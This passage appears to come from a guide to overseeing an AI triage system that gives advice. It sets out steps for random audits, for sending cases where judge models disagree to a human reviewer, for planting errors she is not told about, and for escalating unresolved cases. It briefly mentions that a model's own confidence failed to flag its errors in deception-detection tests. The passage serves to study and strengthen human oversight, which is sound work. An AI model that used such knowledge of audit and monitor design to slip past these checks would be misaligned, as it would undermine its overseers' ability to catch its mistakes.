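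1. **Draw the random audits first, from all the advice.** They are the only fair basis for estimating the overall error rate, and they can catch mistakes that all the judge models share. If 18 of 360 audited cases are wrong after four weeks, the visible error rate is 5%. With a catch rate of 75%, the true rate is probably nearer 6.7%, or more than 300 cases a week.
2. **Send her the cases where the judge models disagree.** Use judges from different developers, and include one that works without a critique. Don't rely on the triage model's own confidence. In Xu and colleagues' tests of detecting deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at showing when it was wrong. Leave these cases out of the error rate, because they are harder than average.
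3. **Mix in planted errors without marking them.** Plant them in copies of old advice, never in advice that staff will act on. Include some correct advice with a false criticism attached, to see whether she rejects good work. If she catches fewer errors with an aid than without it, change the aid.
4. **Have her record a verdict before she sees any help.** She can then read the critique and revise. Keep both verdicts, since the difference between them shows what the aid is doing.
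5. **Recheck the expert's answer when a strong model disagrees with it.** Ask a second expert to look at both answers without knowing which is which.
6. **Escalate what she can't settle.** Give the case more time, then a specialist, then a small panel. Let each of them answer "I can't tell". *READY or Not* (2026) warns that compulsory human review gives false assurance when the reviewers can't actually perform the check. If the panel can't settle a case either, keep it out of the training data, and don't let the model handle cases of that kind until someone finds a way to check them.
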